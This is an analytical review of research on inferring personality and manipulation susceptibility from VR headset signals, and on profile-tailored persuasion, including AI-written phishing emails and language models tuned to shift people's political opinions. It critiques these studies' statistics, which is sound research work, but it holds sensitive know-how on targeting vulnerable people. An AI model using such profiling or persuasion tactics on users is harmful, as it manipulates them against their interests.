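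Zhang and colleagues also report an overall "accuracy" of 69%, ranging from 61% for neuroticism to 76% for extraversion. They do not explain how they turned predicted numbers into right and wrong answers, so readers cannot compare these figures with chance. One of their comparison methods, which in its simplest form uses little more than a person's age and gender, reached 65%. Facial movement values alone scored 56%, speech sounds 56%, the words spoken 55% and posture 54%. They give no score for gaze alone.

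The personality scores that the model had to predict also partly reflected the behavior in its input. Zhang and colleagues did not trust people to describe themselves accurately, so three psychology experts watched each participant in the simulation and revised their questionnaire answers by majority vote. If the experts saw someone tidy the desk three times and raised their conscientiousness score, a model that received the same recording could predict the higher score by detecting the tidying, even if the person's own desk was a mess. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many answers the experts changed. The model's results on the original questionnaire scores would show how much its performance depends on the revisions.

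### A review that found no VR studies

Skala and Kim (2025), in *The Use of Eye Gaze Data and Personality Traits*, reviewed 21 studies and reported that none had used VR. Their review missed the VR studies of personality described above because of the date and scope of its search. The review appeared in June 2025, but Skala and Kim ran the search on 10 March 2022. They searched only the digital libraries of two computing societies, ACM and IEEE, and excluded conference papers. Khatri and colleagues published their virtual shop study the day after the search, in a psychology journal that neither library covers, and the other VR studies appeared in 2024.

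Skala and Kim also conclude that gaze can reveal personality accurately, but their evidence is mixed. Most of the 21 studies combined gaze with other signals such as the voice, facial expressions or head movements, so their accuracies show little about gaze alone. One reported 89% accuracy for agreeableness from a robot's interviews with 15 people. Another, with 21 people who watched emotional pictures and videos, achieved about 90% by combining eye tracking with measurements of sweating. By contrast, a study of 662 high-school students found no conclusive link between specific traits and where the students looked on a learning website.

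### Resting brain activity

Resting EEG, recorded while people sit still with no task, did not predict personality in a study of 289 people, a large group for this field. In *Personality cannot be predicted from the power of resting state EEG*, Korjus, Uusberg and colleagues (2015) trained models on the strength of the signal at different frequencies. The models could not predict any of the Big Five traits or the ten narrower aspects into which psychologists divide them. They failed even though EEG records the brain directly and people have little control over it, which might make it seem a more promising source than gaze.

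A null result can come from a broken method, so Korjus and colleagues ran the same procedure on an easier question, whether a person's eyes were open or closed, and it worked. If they had split their 289 participants into two equal groups, they could have distinguished an accuracy of about 56%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2, from chance. They could have missed a weaker link, but it would be of little use to a profiler.

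*Automatic Recognition of Personality Profiles Using EEG Functional Connectivity during Emotional Processing* (2020) describes the evidence on resting EEG as far from conclusive and instead uses recordings of people processing emotional material. This fits trait activation theory, since a person sitting still has little to react to. If this approach works, inferring personality would depend on controlling what the person sees, which a VR app does.

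The CoScience EEG-Personality Project, a large collaboration, has since tested another lasting trait, intelligence. *Sleepiness but neither fluid nor crystallized intelligence can be predicted* (2025) reports that resting EEG predicted neither the ability to solve new problems nor accumulated knowledge, but did reproduce known links with how sleepy people felt at the time. As in the rollercoaster and workload experiments, a passing state was easier to detect than a lasting trait.

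Resting EEG does carry some information about abilities, however. *Mapping Executive Function Performance Based on Resting-State EEG in Healthy Individuals* (2026) reviewed 63 studies of executive functions, the skills people use to plan, hold information in mind and ignore distractions. People whose alpha waves cycle faster tended to be better at ignoring interference. The studies varied widely in their methods, and a group tendency does not show how well a model would rank a new individual.

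EEG is also very good for identifying people. *A resource for assessing information processing in the developing brain* (2017) cites a study that used resting EEG to recognise individuals, with a sensitivity of up to 88% (the share of genuine cases correctly matched) and a specificity of 99.5% (one impostor in 200 wrongly accepted). In other work, the strength of the alpha and beta bands was almost as stable from one recording to the next as a good questionnaire score. Like gaze direction, resting EEG therefore identified people better than it profiled them.

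### EEG and gaze together

Adding a second signal could help if each provides information the other lacks. In *Reading the Eyes in VR*, Abrar, Sharmin and Barmaki (July 2026) combined EEG and gaze to predict a social skill. Participants took the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, which shows 36 photographs of the area around a person's eyes and asks which of four words best describes what the person is thinking or feeling. Eight people took it in a headset and eight at a desktop computer, all wearing a four-electrode EEG headband. Recording errors made the data from another four people unusable.

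For each photograph, the researchers computed 24 EEG features and three gaze features, which gave 972 features per person. They trained models on 15 people, predicted the total score of the sixteenth, and repeated this until they had tested everyone. They measured success with

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average score).

A perfect model scores 1. In this kind of test with 16 people, a model that ignored the signals and predicted, for each person, the average of the other 15 would score about −0.14.

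| Model | EEG only | Gaze only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | −0.19 | −0.48 | 0.29 |
| XGBoost | −1.04 | −0.70 | 0.63 |
| Gradient boosting | −1.57 | −1.05 | 0.32 |
| Bagging | −0.16 | −0.36 | 0.22 |

Each signal alone predicted worse than ignoring the data, and the combination did better with all four models. The best model was off by 1.7 points on average. Two signals can work better together than separately, for instance if brain activity is informative only when one knows how long the person looked. But 16 people are far too few to establish such a relationship among 972 features, even though the researchers compressed them first. The combination's accuracy also varied widely between the four models. Abrar and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and ask for larger samples.

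They also tried to predict whether people would get each question right. The best F1 score was 0.81, but participants answered about 65% of the questions correctly, so a model that always predicted that the person would be right would score 0.79.

The predicted score is also not the same as a lasting trait. Abrar and colleagues note that the test gives the score without EEG. They treat it as performance on one particular task, because researchers dispute what the test measures. Critics have found that answers to its questions are not very consistent with each other, and that vocabulary, education and culture affect the results. Even a model that predicted the score perfectly could therefore be detecting how well people know words for moods.

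### Anxiety, ADHD and autism

Some lasting traits are medical, and revealing them could do more harm than revealing extraversion. They may also be easier to detect, because clinicians define several conditions partly by behaviour that sensors can record, such as avoiding eye contact or losing attention.

Most of the evidence on anxiety comes from differences between groups. Tsigeman and colleagues cite studies in which people with anxiety or depression looked longer than others at threatening or unpleasant images. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which patients with social anxiety disorder averted their gaze while giving a speech in VR. Autistic people often score lower than others on the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, according to Abrar and colleagues, but that difference is in their answers, not in their eye movements or EEG.

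Researchers studying ADHD have used virtual classrooms, where a child does an attention test among distractions while the headset records how much their head moves. Saboundji and colleagues tried to predict attention outside the context of ADHD, using a pen-and-paper test in which participants scan rows of dots and mark every group of four. From gaze in the VR game, the best models sorted people into faster and slower scanners with an F1 of 77, and into more and less accurate ones with an F1 of 79, where guessing gives 50. These scores are further above guessing than the same team's personality scores, perhaps because searching for dots is similar to searching for defective pictures in the game. The sample of 28 participants and the selection of features limit this result as they do the personality results.

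A reliable difference between groups can still be a poor guide to individuals. Suppose people with an anxiety disorder look away from faces more than others do, by an average of half a standard deviation, which psychologists call a medium-sized difference. The best simple cut-off would classify about 60% of each group correctly. Among 1,000 users of an app, 50 of whom have the disorder, it would flag 30 of those 50 and 380 of the others. Only 7% of the people it flagged would have the disorder. The rest might have looked away because they were shy, tired or looking at something behind the avatar.

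## Susceptibility to manipulation as something to predict

Knowing that a customer is anxious or extraverted is useful to a salesperson only if it helps predict how the customer will respond to a sales pitch. The salesperson needs to know the customer's susceptibility, or how much the pitch would change what the customer does. Susceptibility is much harder to measure than a personality score or a purchase because it is the difference between two outcomes, what the customer would do with the pitch and without it.

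### The difference an attempt makes

Let *Y*(1) be what a person does if somebody tries to influence them, and *Y*(0) what the same person does if nobody tries. For a purchase, each is 1 if the person buys and 0 if they don't. Let *X* stand for whatever is known about the person beforehand, such as their age or an hour of their gaze data. The susceptibility of people with characteristics *x* is

τ(*x*) = E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0) | *X* = *x*],

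where E means the average over everyone with those characteristics.

Suppose a virtual shop can put pressure on customers by showing a countdown to the end of an offer, and two customers respond like this:

| | Buys unprompted | Buys under pressure | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 60% | 62% | 2 points |
| Person B | 10% | 30% | 20 points |

Showing the countdown would add two sales per 100 people like A and 20 per 100 people like B. A model trained on purchase records would rank A above B, because A is more likely to buy with or without the countdown. A model can therefore predict purchases very well and still rank people's susceptibility in the wrong order.

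Susceptibility in this sense depends on more than how easily led a person is. Pressure can add at most one percentage point to the purchase rate of someone who already buys 99% of the time. Susceptibility also depends on the kind of pressure, since a customer might respond to a countdown and ignore a friendly shop assistant. It can be negative if pressure makes a customer leave.

### Why it takes an experiment

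If the shop shows B the countdown and B buys, nobody can know whether B would have bought anyway. Purchase records don't settle this, because shops don't usually choose at random which customers to pressure. Suppose the software shows the countdown only to customers who have looked at a product for a long time, and 40% of them buy, compared with 15% of everyone else. The countdown would appear to add 25 percentage points even if it did nothing.

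Randomising removes this bias. If a coin toss decides who sees the countdown, the customers who see it and those who don't are alike on average. Among customers who share characteristics *x*, the difference in purchases between the two groups then estimates τ(*x*).

A comparison with a control group gives the average effect but doesn't identify the people who were affected. *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026) tested phishing emails on 101 people. The click rate was 12% for control emails and 54% for personalised emails written entirely by AI. If the people who received each kind were otherwise alike, at least 42% of them would have clicked the personalised email but not the control, but the click rates don't show which people these were.

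Researchers can check predictions of extraversion against questionnaire scores, but they have no true value of τ for any individual. They can instead test a model by having it rank new people by predicted susceptibility, randomising the influence attempt, and checking whether the attempt has a larger effect on people ranked high than on those ranked low.

### Why it takes so many people

Detecting an interaction, which is a difference in effect between two groups, usually takes far more people than detecting the average effect. Andrew Gelman (2023) explains why in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*. In an experiment with *N* people, half of whom receive the influence attempt, the standard error of the average effect (the typical size of its sampling error) is 2σ/√*N*, where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. If the people are then split into two equal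 groups, comparing the effect in each group uses four averages of only *N*/4 people each, and the standard error doubles to 4σ/√*N*.

Gelman then assumes that the difference between the groups is half the average effect, so the ratio of signal to error is a quarter of what it was. Because error shrinks with the square root of the number of people, a study needs 4² = 16 times as many people to make up for this. The multiple depends heavily on how much the groups differ. The first three rows of the table are Gelman's examples, and the last applies the same reasoning to the two buyers.

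| Effect in one group | Effect in the other | Average effect | Difference | People needed, compared with the average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25 | 20 | 10 | 16 times as many |
| 10 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 4 times as many |
| 0 | 40 | 20 | 40 | The same number |
| 2 | 20 | 11 | 18 | 1.5 times as many |

A and B are easy to tell apart because they were invented to be very different. More realistically, the countdown might raise purchases from 30% to 40% on average. A study needs about 700 people to have an 80% chance of detecting this. If the countdown raised purchases by 12.5 points for half the customers and 7.5 points for the other half, a study would need about 11,300 people to have the same chance of detecting the difference between the halves. With 700 people, it would have only a 10% chance. By Gelman's calculation, the estimates of this difference that reached statistical significance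 would be more than three times too large on average.

These figures assume that the researchers know which group each person belongs to, but a model can only estimate this from sensor data. Suppose half of all customers are like A, half are like B, and the model sorts 60% of them correctly. Those it labels susceptible would gain 12.8 points on average and the others 9.2. The difference shrinks from 18 points to 3.6, so detecting it takes 25 times as many people.

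A seller might still profit from such a weak model. Showing the countdown to a million people labelled susceptible would add about 128,000 sales, compared with 110,000 for a million people chosen at random. A seller may also find it easier than a university to collect enough data. The largest of the VR personality experiments had 150 participants, while a popular app could randomise a sales prompt among its users as part of normal business.

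### General dispositions

People can be susceptible to manipulation because they are easily influenced in general, because they are more easily swayed by one tactic or on one topic, or because they are in a vulnerable moment. A profiler would need different evidence to identify each kind of susceptibility.

Psychologists measure the general disposition with questionnaires. In suggestibility questionnaires, people report how readily they pick up ideas and feelings from others, and in gullibility questionnaires, how easily others fool them. In persuasion-principle questionnaires, they report how far they go along with things like authority, scarcity or what everyone else is doing. These self-reports may be wrong, since a gullible person may not know that they are gullible. The questionnaires also don't compare what people do under pressure with what they do without it.

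Asking more questions about the same characteristic also makes its measurement more reliable. If one question has a reliability of ρ, the standard formula for the reliability of *k* similar questions together is *k*ρ/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ). A single question with a reliability of 0.3 is mostly noise, but ten such questions together have a reliability of 0.81. Surveys that cover many characteristics with only a few questions each therefore tend to understate how strongly each characteristic is related to behaviour.

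*Profiling User Vulnerability to Phishing Through Psychological and Behavioral Factors* (Formisano, Gentile and colleagues, 2026) probably shares this limitation. It analysed data from 1,086 people, most of them Italian, who answered a questionnaire about their background, personality and habits and then judged whether each of ten emails was genuine or fraudulent. The questionnaire covered about two dozen characteristics, but attentive participants typically spent only about four minutes on it, so it can't have asked much about each. On average, participants spotted 72% of the phishing emails they received.

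| Characteristic | Correlation with the share of phishing emails spotted |
|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 |
| Years of job experience | 0.24 |
| Computer knowledge | 0.19 |
| Responsiveness to authority | −0.08 |
| Agreeableness | −0.08 |
| Responsiveness to consistency | 0.07 |
| Emotional stability | 0.06 |
| Openness | −0.06 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.05 |
| Responsiveness to scarcity | −0.04 |
| Extraversion | −0.02 |
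| Responsiveness to what others do | −0.02 |

Age and years of job experience, which tend to rise together, were the best predictors of test scores. By the median-split formula, a correlation of 0.25 would put about 58% of people in the correct half, and a correlation of 0.08 about 53%. A headset that inferred everyone's personality answers perfectly would therefore have revealed very little about their test scores. Estimating age, which models can do roughly from head and hand movements, would have been more useful, although the sample's average age was 31 and the relationship may not hold among much older people.

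The true links may be stronger than these correlations suggest, because the email test was also noisy. A participant could receive as few as three phishing emails. If the authority measure and the email test each had a reliability of 0.3, the observed correlation of −0.08 would correspond to a true one of about −0.28. Without the actual reliabilities, we can't tell whether the true relationship is moderate or weak.

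The score is also an imperfect measure of susceptibility. It counts only the phishing emails a person caught, so somebody who called every email fraudulent would score 100%. And it measures how well people spot fraud when asked to look for it, with no comparison to show how much the emails changed their behaviour.

Formisano and colleagues also found that participants who were worse at spotting phishing tended to decide faster. Self-reported impulsivity did not correlate significantly with performance, but more impulsive people tended to decide faster (a correlation of −0.18 with response time). Almost any app can measure how quickly somebody decides, without an eye camera.

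### Weakness to one tactic

A person who ignores a fake prize may obey a fake message from their boss. Phishing emails often use principles of persuasion described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, such as authority, reciprocity (the urge to return a favour) and consistency (the urge to follow through on a small first step). Formisano and colleagues cite one study in which authority and consistency best predicted whether phishing emails succeeded, and another in which liking did, even though many phishing emails rely on urgency.

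Those results describe which tactics work best on people in general. Finding which tactic works best on one person means estimating a separate τ for each tactic and comparing them, which requires even more data. Formisano and colleagues also cite earlier research that linked extraversion, openness and neuroticism to susceptibility to certain kinds of phishing, such as messages that promise rewards or cause stress. If these links are real, a single score for general susceptibility would miss them, because a trait that makes someone vulnerable to one kind of message might have no effect with another.

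### Vulnerable moments

Tiredness, craving or distraction could make a normally careful person easier to influence for a few minutes. Headset signals reveal passing states better than lasting traits, so they seem best suited to finding these moments. But the profiler also has to know that the state makes people more susceptible, and the evidence on that is mixed.

Hassanin, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and privacy in virtual reality commerce*, a review of data collection in VR shopping, cite research suggesting that people under a heavy mental load make more impulsive decisions. They warn that a shop could respond to signs of overload with flash sales or more expensive products. By contrast, Xu and Rajivan (2026), in *Eye Tracking Study to Analyze Context Encoding During Phishing Decision Making*, found that neither mental load nor fatigue significantly affected phishing susceptibility.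 They had 48 students respond to 50 emails, some while solving puzzles to increase their mental load. Later trials showed only a marginal increase in the students' general tendency to respond. A study of this size could have missed a small effect, but the result is a reason not to assume that an overloaded person is easy to manipulate.

Physical discomfort may affect susceptibility to manipulation more in a headset than on a phone. In *Rushed by Discomfort, Trapped by Immersion*, Hadan, Valiquette and colleagues (2026) surveyed 481 users about eight scenarios from commercial VR apps that used deceptive design to get people to give up personal data. They conclude that such designs can exploit bodily strain as well as mental weaknesses, and call this "Ergonomic Susceptibility". For example, a person whose neck hurts might accept a permission request just to dismiss it.

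The survey's finding that people could become more likely to accept invasive data collection concerns a different mechanism, since it applied to requests framed as necessary to preserve immersion, the feeling of being inside the virtual world. The survey therefore supports the idea that both strain and immersion can make people vulnerable, but it doesn't show how much more often the same person would agree when uncomfortable than when comfortable. Measuring that would require randomising the discomfort or the timing of the request, and recording what people did.

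Users often recognised the manipulation, but Hadan and colleagues found that experience of similar tricks outside VR could leave them resigned to losing their privacy. Noticing an attempt to influence them therefore doesn't always lead people to resist it. A profiler who assumed that signs of suspicion, such as a long look at the small print, were signs of resistance could misjudge these users.

### Eye movements in virtual shops

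Gaze can show what a shopper wants. According to Hassanin and colleagues, a 2020 study by Pfeiffer and colleagues distinguished VR shoppers looking for something specific from those browsing, with 85% accuracy after 15 seconds of eye tracking. Other research cited by Hassanin and colleagues found that shoppers pay more attention to the products they value most.

Neither result measures susceptibility. Long looks at a product probably predict that somebody will buy it, so they are a good way to find person A. The shopping motive is more promising, because a person with a specific purchase in mind may be harder to sway than one who is browsing. Hassanin and colleagues report that browsers also preferred more special offers, but a browser might like an offer without buying anything because of it.

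The review's most detailed account of how these signals could be used to exploit people goes through personality. It cites a study in which neuroticism was positively related to impulsive buying, and suggests that retailers could aim limited-time promotions at neurotic customers. Each step weakens the prediction. Suppose a model's estimate of neuroticism correlates at 0.3 with the trait, the trait at 0.2 with impulsive buying, and impulsive buying at 0.3 with how much a promotion changes what somebody buys. If the estimate is related to susceptibility only through these steps, its correlation with susceptibility is the product of the three, about 0.02. A model trained directly on how people respond to promotions could skip the personality step and might do better, but the shop would first have to run the randomised experiment needed to measure those responses.

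### Reading suspicious emails

Phishing studies come closer to measuring susceptibility to manipulation, because they record people's eyes while someone tries to deceive them. In Xu and Rajivan's study, eye measurements strongly predicted whether people responded to an email. People were more likely to respond if their first look at a part of the email lasted longer and if they made more saccades, and less likely if their pupils were larger. But the emails included legitimate and promotional messages as well as fraudulent ones, so a model that predicts responses may be detecting interest in an email rather than failure to notice fraud. The study also recorded people's eyes while they were deciding. Someone about to reply to an email may read it more closely, so the measurements may reflect a choice already under way.

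The same problem affects an earlier study in which heat maps of mouse and eye movements identified 65% of the cases where people fell for phishing websites. *Revealing the Hidden Effects of Phishing Emails* (Abdrabou, Dietz et al., 2023) cites this result and reports that paying little attention to the important parts of a page could be a sign that somebody was being fooled. This may help a warning system step in before the person enters a password, but it is less useful to a fraudster, who wants to know whom to target before sending anything.

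Abdrabou and colleagues had 39 people sort 36 emails, nine of them phishing, for an imaginary boss while a webcam estimated their gaze and software recorded their mouse movements. People behaved differently with phishing emails. Their mouse movements differed more for important emails, and their gaze differed more for neutral emails and advertisements. Because the experiment compared emails, it shows that a deceptive message can change how people read, but not which people are easier to deceive.

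*Research studies cyberattacks through the lens of EEG and eye tracking* (2015) describes a University of Alabama at Birmingham study that recorded EEG and gaze while people faced phishing and malware attacks. As with gaze, predicting susceptibility from EEG would require recording people before the attack and comparing their behavior during it with what they do when nobody attacks.

In *User Experiences with Suspicious Emails in Virtual Reality Headsets* (Sharevski, Vander Loop and colleagues, 2026), 20 people used an Apple Vision Pro and 20 a Meta Quest 3 to go through the spam folders of their own Gmail accounts. The researchers had secretly sent each of them a harmless email designed to trigger Gmail's warnings. They asked participants to say what they would do with suspicious emails without clicking on anything, but two Vision Pro users clicked the link and one Quest user opened the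 attachment.

The researchers attribute all three to accidental clicks caused by the headsets' controls. This seems plausible, and the Quest user cried out in surprise. But the two Vision Pro users looked uncomfortable and said little, and both accepted oversensitive controls as an explanation after the researchers suggested it. Accidental clicks would not be evidence of persuasion. People would presumably make them on an ordinary newsletter too, so subtracting a control condition would remove them from τ.

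About 75% of the participants who saw a warning banner said they wouldn't interact with the email, compared with 20% of those who saw none. Some of this gap would probably exist without the banner, as with the countdown shown only to interested customers, because Gmail chose which emails got a banner and presumably chose the ones that looked most suspicious. The researchers recorded only audio and were not trying to measure how often phishing succeeds, so their study can't link headset signals to susceptibility.

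### Craving under social pressure

The design closest to a measurement of τ comes from research on vaping. *Psychophysiological Responses in Virtual Reality for Assessing Current Nicotine Use* (Wei, Van and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned pilot study of 40 people aged 18 to 21, half of whom vape and half of whom never have. Each person will experience a neutral scene, a scene with vaping cues, and a scene with vaping cues and social pressure. The order of the last two will vary between participants. The researchers will record gaze, heart rate and skin conductance (a measure of sweating), and ask about cravings after each cue scene. By March 2026 they had enrolled seven people.

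Because each participant goes through the vaping scene with and without pressure, subtracting one craving score from the other gives an estimate of how much the pressure affected that person. The estimate is noisy because cravings also change for other reasons, but it removes lasting differences between people. This is partly why the researchers calculate that they need only 34 people to detect whether social pressure affects vapers and nonvapers differently. The calculation also assumes a medium-sized difference, which is much more optimistic than the assumption behind Gelman's factor of 16.

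The main aim is to see whether the signals distinguish people who vape from people who don't, which is closer to profiling than to predicting τ. The researchers will also test whether the signals are related to nonvapers' self-reported susceptibility to start vaping. With 20 nonvapers, a correlation has to exceed about 0.44 to be statistically significant, so this part can detect only a strong relationship. The study measures craving rather than whether anyone vapes, and a person may feel a strong craving under pressure and still refuse.

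### What a direct test would look like

None of these studies used headset signals recorded before an influence attempt to predict how much the attempt would change a person's behaviour. An experiment in a virtual shop could test whether such predictions work. Participants would first explore the shop for ten minutes without any sales pressure while the headset recorded their gaze, face and movements. They would then receive a small budget and see 20 offers, one at a time, and could keep whatever they bought and any money they didn't spend. For each offer, the software would choose at random whether to show a countdown.

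The researchers would train a model on some participants, use it to predict the susceptibility of others from their first ten minutes, and split these new people into a more susceptible and a less susceptible half. If the model worked, the countdown would increase purchases more in the half predicted to be more susceptible. Suppose again that the countdown raises purchases from 30% to 40% on average, that τ varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that the model's predictions correlate with τ at about 0.3. Purchases would then rise by about 12.5 points in the more susceptible half and 7.5 points in the other. Besides the people used to train the model, the test would need about 11,300 people with one offer each, or about 700 with 20 offers each. The lower figure is right only if the countdown works as well on the twentieth offer as on the first, and people may well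 learn to ignore it.

The model should also have to beat a simpler one that uses only age and what people bought without pressure. A shop already has its purchase records and can often find out customers' ages. If gaze and facial movements don't improve on the simpler model's predictions, the headset's sensors don't make people easier to target, even if the full model predicts τ well.

Small changes to the design would separate the different kinds of susceptibility. Replacing half of the countdowns with a recommendation from an expert avatar would show whether the people who respond to one tactic also respond to the other. A second session a month later would show whether the same people were still susceptible, which would suggest a lasting disposition. To test for vulnerable moments, researchers could use the signals from the seconds before each offer to check whether the countdown works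 better on the same person when they seem tired or overloaded. Since the software randomises every countdown, a general tendency to buy more when tired wouldn't be mistaken for a greater response to pressure.

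## Messages matched to a stored profile

A profile can help a seller in a virtual shop predict which customers a countdown would sway. It can also help the seller choose what to say to each customer, for example by showing an outgoing person a party and a shy person a quiet evening at home. This is called stored-profile targeting, because the persuader picks a message in advance to suit attributes already inferred about someone. It works better than sending everyone the same message only if different people respond best to different messages.

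The apparent value of a profile depends on what the matched message is compared with. Comparing it with no message measures the message's whole persuasive effect, most of which may have nothing to do with the match. Comparing it with a message meant for the opposite type of person shows the difference between using a right profile and a wrong one. Only a comparison with a good general-purpose message shows what a seller gains by having a profile.

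### Facebook adverts for introverts and extraverts

The best-known test is by Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*. Facebook did not let advertisers target personality directly, so the researchers used a single Like, a user's public mark of approval for a page or topic, in place of each person's profile. They had a database of millions of users' Likes and answers to a 100-question personality questionnaire, and for each trait they picked the Likes whose fans had the highest and lowest average scores. For example, they took liking "Stargate" as a sign of introversion and liking "Making People Laugh" as a sign of extraversion.

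In the first experiment, a British beauty retailer ran adverts for a week, some written for introverts and others for extraverts, and showed both kinds to both groups. The campaign reached about 3.1 million women and led to 390 purchases. The table gives purchases per million women reached.

| Audience | Adverts for introverts | Adverts for extraverts |
|---|---|---|
| Introverted | 159 | 81 |
| Extraverted | 114 | 144 |

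Matched adverts sold to 151 women per million and mismatched ones to 98. That is 54% more, or an extra 53 purchases per million (about 0.005 percentage points). The retailer spent about £8 on advertising per purchase with matched adverts and £13 with mismatched ones. The click rate was 0.33% either way, so the whole difference came from how many purchases followed each click.

A retailer with no profiles could have tested both sets of adverts and shown everybody the better one, the set for introverts. With equal numbers of introverts and extraverts, the table's figures imply that this would have made 136 sales per million, so matching added only 15 per million. Even that gain depends on extraverts having bought 117 times after adverts meant for them and 90 times after the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

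The second experiment advertised a crossword app to people high and low in openness, with an advert written for each group. After seeing the matched advert, 0.66% of people installed the app, compared with 0.51% after the mismatched one. The gain came from people low in openness, 0.96% of whom installed the app after the matched advert and 0.41% after the mismatched one. People high in openness installed it slightly more often after the mismatched advert (0.54% against 0.48%). Showing everyone the advert for people low in openness would have worked at least as well as matching.

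Only the third experiment used an ordinary advert for comparison. Its audience was fans of similar games, who were mostly introverted. Matz and colleagues replaced the company's excited text for a puzzle game with a calmer one about winding down after a hard day, and installs rose from 0.32% to 0.37%. Because there was no extraverted audience, the experiment could not show whether the calm text suited introverts or appealed more to people in general, although Matz and colleagues report other evidence that general appeal was not the whole explanation.

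### The delivery system as a rival explanation

Eckles, Gordon and Johnson objected in 2018 that these were not true randomised experiments. An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience, but the platform's software selects which members see each advert, favouring those it predicts will respond. The women who saw the matched adverts may therefore have differed from those who saw the mismatched ones. Braun and Schwartz (2024) call this "divergent delivery" and explain how it can change the size or even reverse the direction of a measured effect.

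Suppose half of an audience buys at a rate of 180 per million and the other half at 20 per million, whichever advert they see. An advert shown equally to both halves makes 100 sales per million. If the software shows a second advert to the keener half 80% of the time, that advert makes 148 sales per million. Its wording seems to have raised sales by 48%, although it had no effect.

Later evidence confirms that wording can influence delivery. El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026), in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, ran adverts for a travel article on Meta's platforms without restricting the audience. An advert with a picture and no text reached an audience that was 63% men. When a language model added text in a style meant for women, the share of men fell to 54%. In two of three versions, text aimed at people over 55 cut their share of the audience from 14% to 8%. In the example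 above, a shift of eight points towards keener buyers would raise sales from 100 to only 113 per million, so a single skew of this size could not explain a 54% gain. But delivery can skew on many characteristics at once, most of which the advertiser cannot see.

In *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and colleagues accepted that delivery software can threaten the validity of such studies in general but argued that it was unlikely to explain their results. The first experiment somewhat supports this argument. Software that found better buyers for one set of adverts would have raised those adverts' sales in both audiences. To produce the pattern in the table, it would have had to find better buyers for the introvert adverts among introverts and for the extravert adverts among extraverts. That is possible, because the software uses an advert's content to predict who will respond, and the equal click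 rates do not rule it out. The field experiments therefore show that matched campaigns sold more than mismatched ones, but not how much of the gain came from persuasion.

### Language models with and without a profile

Writing a separate message for every type of person used to be expensive, but language models have made it cheap. Early results on whether this tailoring works conflicted. In 2024, Matz and colleagues found that messages tailored to a reader's profile were more persuasive across several topics, while Hackenburg and Margetts found that political messages tailored to demographic details did no better than untailored ones. Larger and better-controlled trials followed.

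In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people each had a ten-minute online debate with either another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after. Compared with participants whose opponent was a person without these details, those who debated GPT-4 with the details moved 0.36 points further towards their opponent's side and had 81% greater odds of ending with higher agreement with their opponent.

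The 81% figure reflects both GPT-4's general skill and its access to the profile. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the personal details isolates the effect of the profile. Salvi and colleagues first reported this difference as statistically significant, but in September 2026 they published an *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error. Access to the details raised the odds of higher agreement by an estimated 49%, with a confidence interval from −3% to +128%. If 40% of people would have ended above a given level of agreement after debating GPT-4 without the details, the estimate implies about 50% with them, with an interval from 39% to 60%. The debates therefore suggest that personal details make GPT-4 more persuasive, but they don't establish it.

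*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a study with enough participants to measure a small benefit from personalizing messages precisely. Nearly 77,000 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models about a political issue and rated their agreement on a scale from 0 to 100. Some of the models received the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it. The researchers trained others on this kind of data and nine demographic and political details. They also trained a model to pick the most persuasive reply for each person.

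Personalisation shifted opinions by 0.43 points more than the same kind of conversation without personal information, and no personalisation method added more than one point. Telling the model to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinions by 8.3 points relative to people who had no persuasive conversation. Telling it to provide facts and evidence added another 2.3 points, about five times as much as personalisation.

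Argyle and colleagues (2025) also found that neither tailored messages nor interactive conversations were much more persuasive than a single generic message. According to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026), people who read the opposing arguments moved 2.5 to 4 points towards them on average with every method.

These political trials measured opinions, and results for behaviour may differ. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that the conditions that changed attitudes most did not change behaviour most. For example, instructing a model to provide information about an issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting people to sign a petition. Hackenburg and colleagues' 0.43 points may therefore be a poor guide to what a profile would add to sales.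 They also never gave their models a personality profile.

### Matching style, background and values

Several 2026 trials tested which parts of a profile are useful. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 people ranked three anonymised pharmaceutical stocks, discussed them with an AI that argued for a ranking chosen in advance, and then ranked them again. The AI adapted its manner of speaking to the Big Five profiles of one group, framed its arguments around the demographic details and values of a second, did both for a third, and did neither for a fourth. The recommendation and evidence were the same in all four groups.

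Framing the arguments around people's circumstances raised the share who reconsidered their ranking from 35% to 59%. With about 120 people in each group, the true gain could plausibly be between 12 and 36 percentage points. Matching the AI's style to personality had no reliable effect on decisions, though a trial of this size could easily have missed an effect of ten points. Participants noticed the personalisation and said it had influenced them more, but they did not rate the AI as more trustworthy or correct.

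Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, found the opposite for a cruder kind of tailoring. Their 407 participants decided whether a fictional city should approve a flood-defence budget that experts had recommended, then talked to an assistant that argued against the experts. One version told participants it would explain things in terms of their job, studies or hobbies, and used analogies from them. The neutral version, with neither tailoring nor a warm tone, reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Adding either one made the assistant less persuasive, and adding both made it about as persuasive as the neutral version. One possible reason for the conflict with Rahman and colleagues is that a person's values and finances are relevant to an investment, whereas their hobbies have little to do with a flood barrier.

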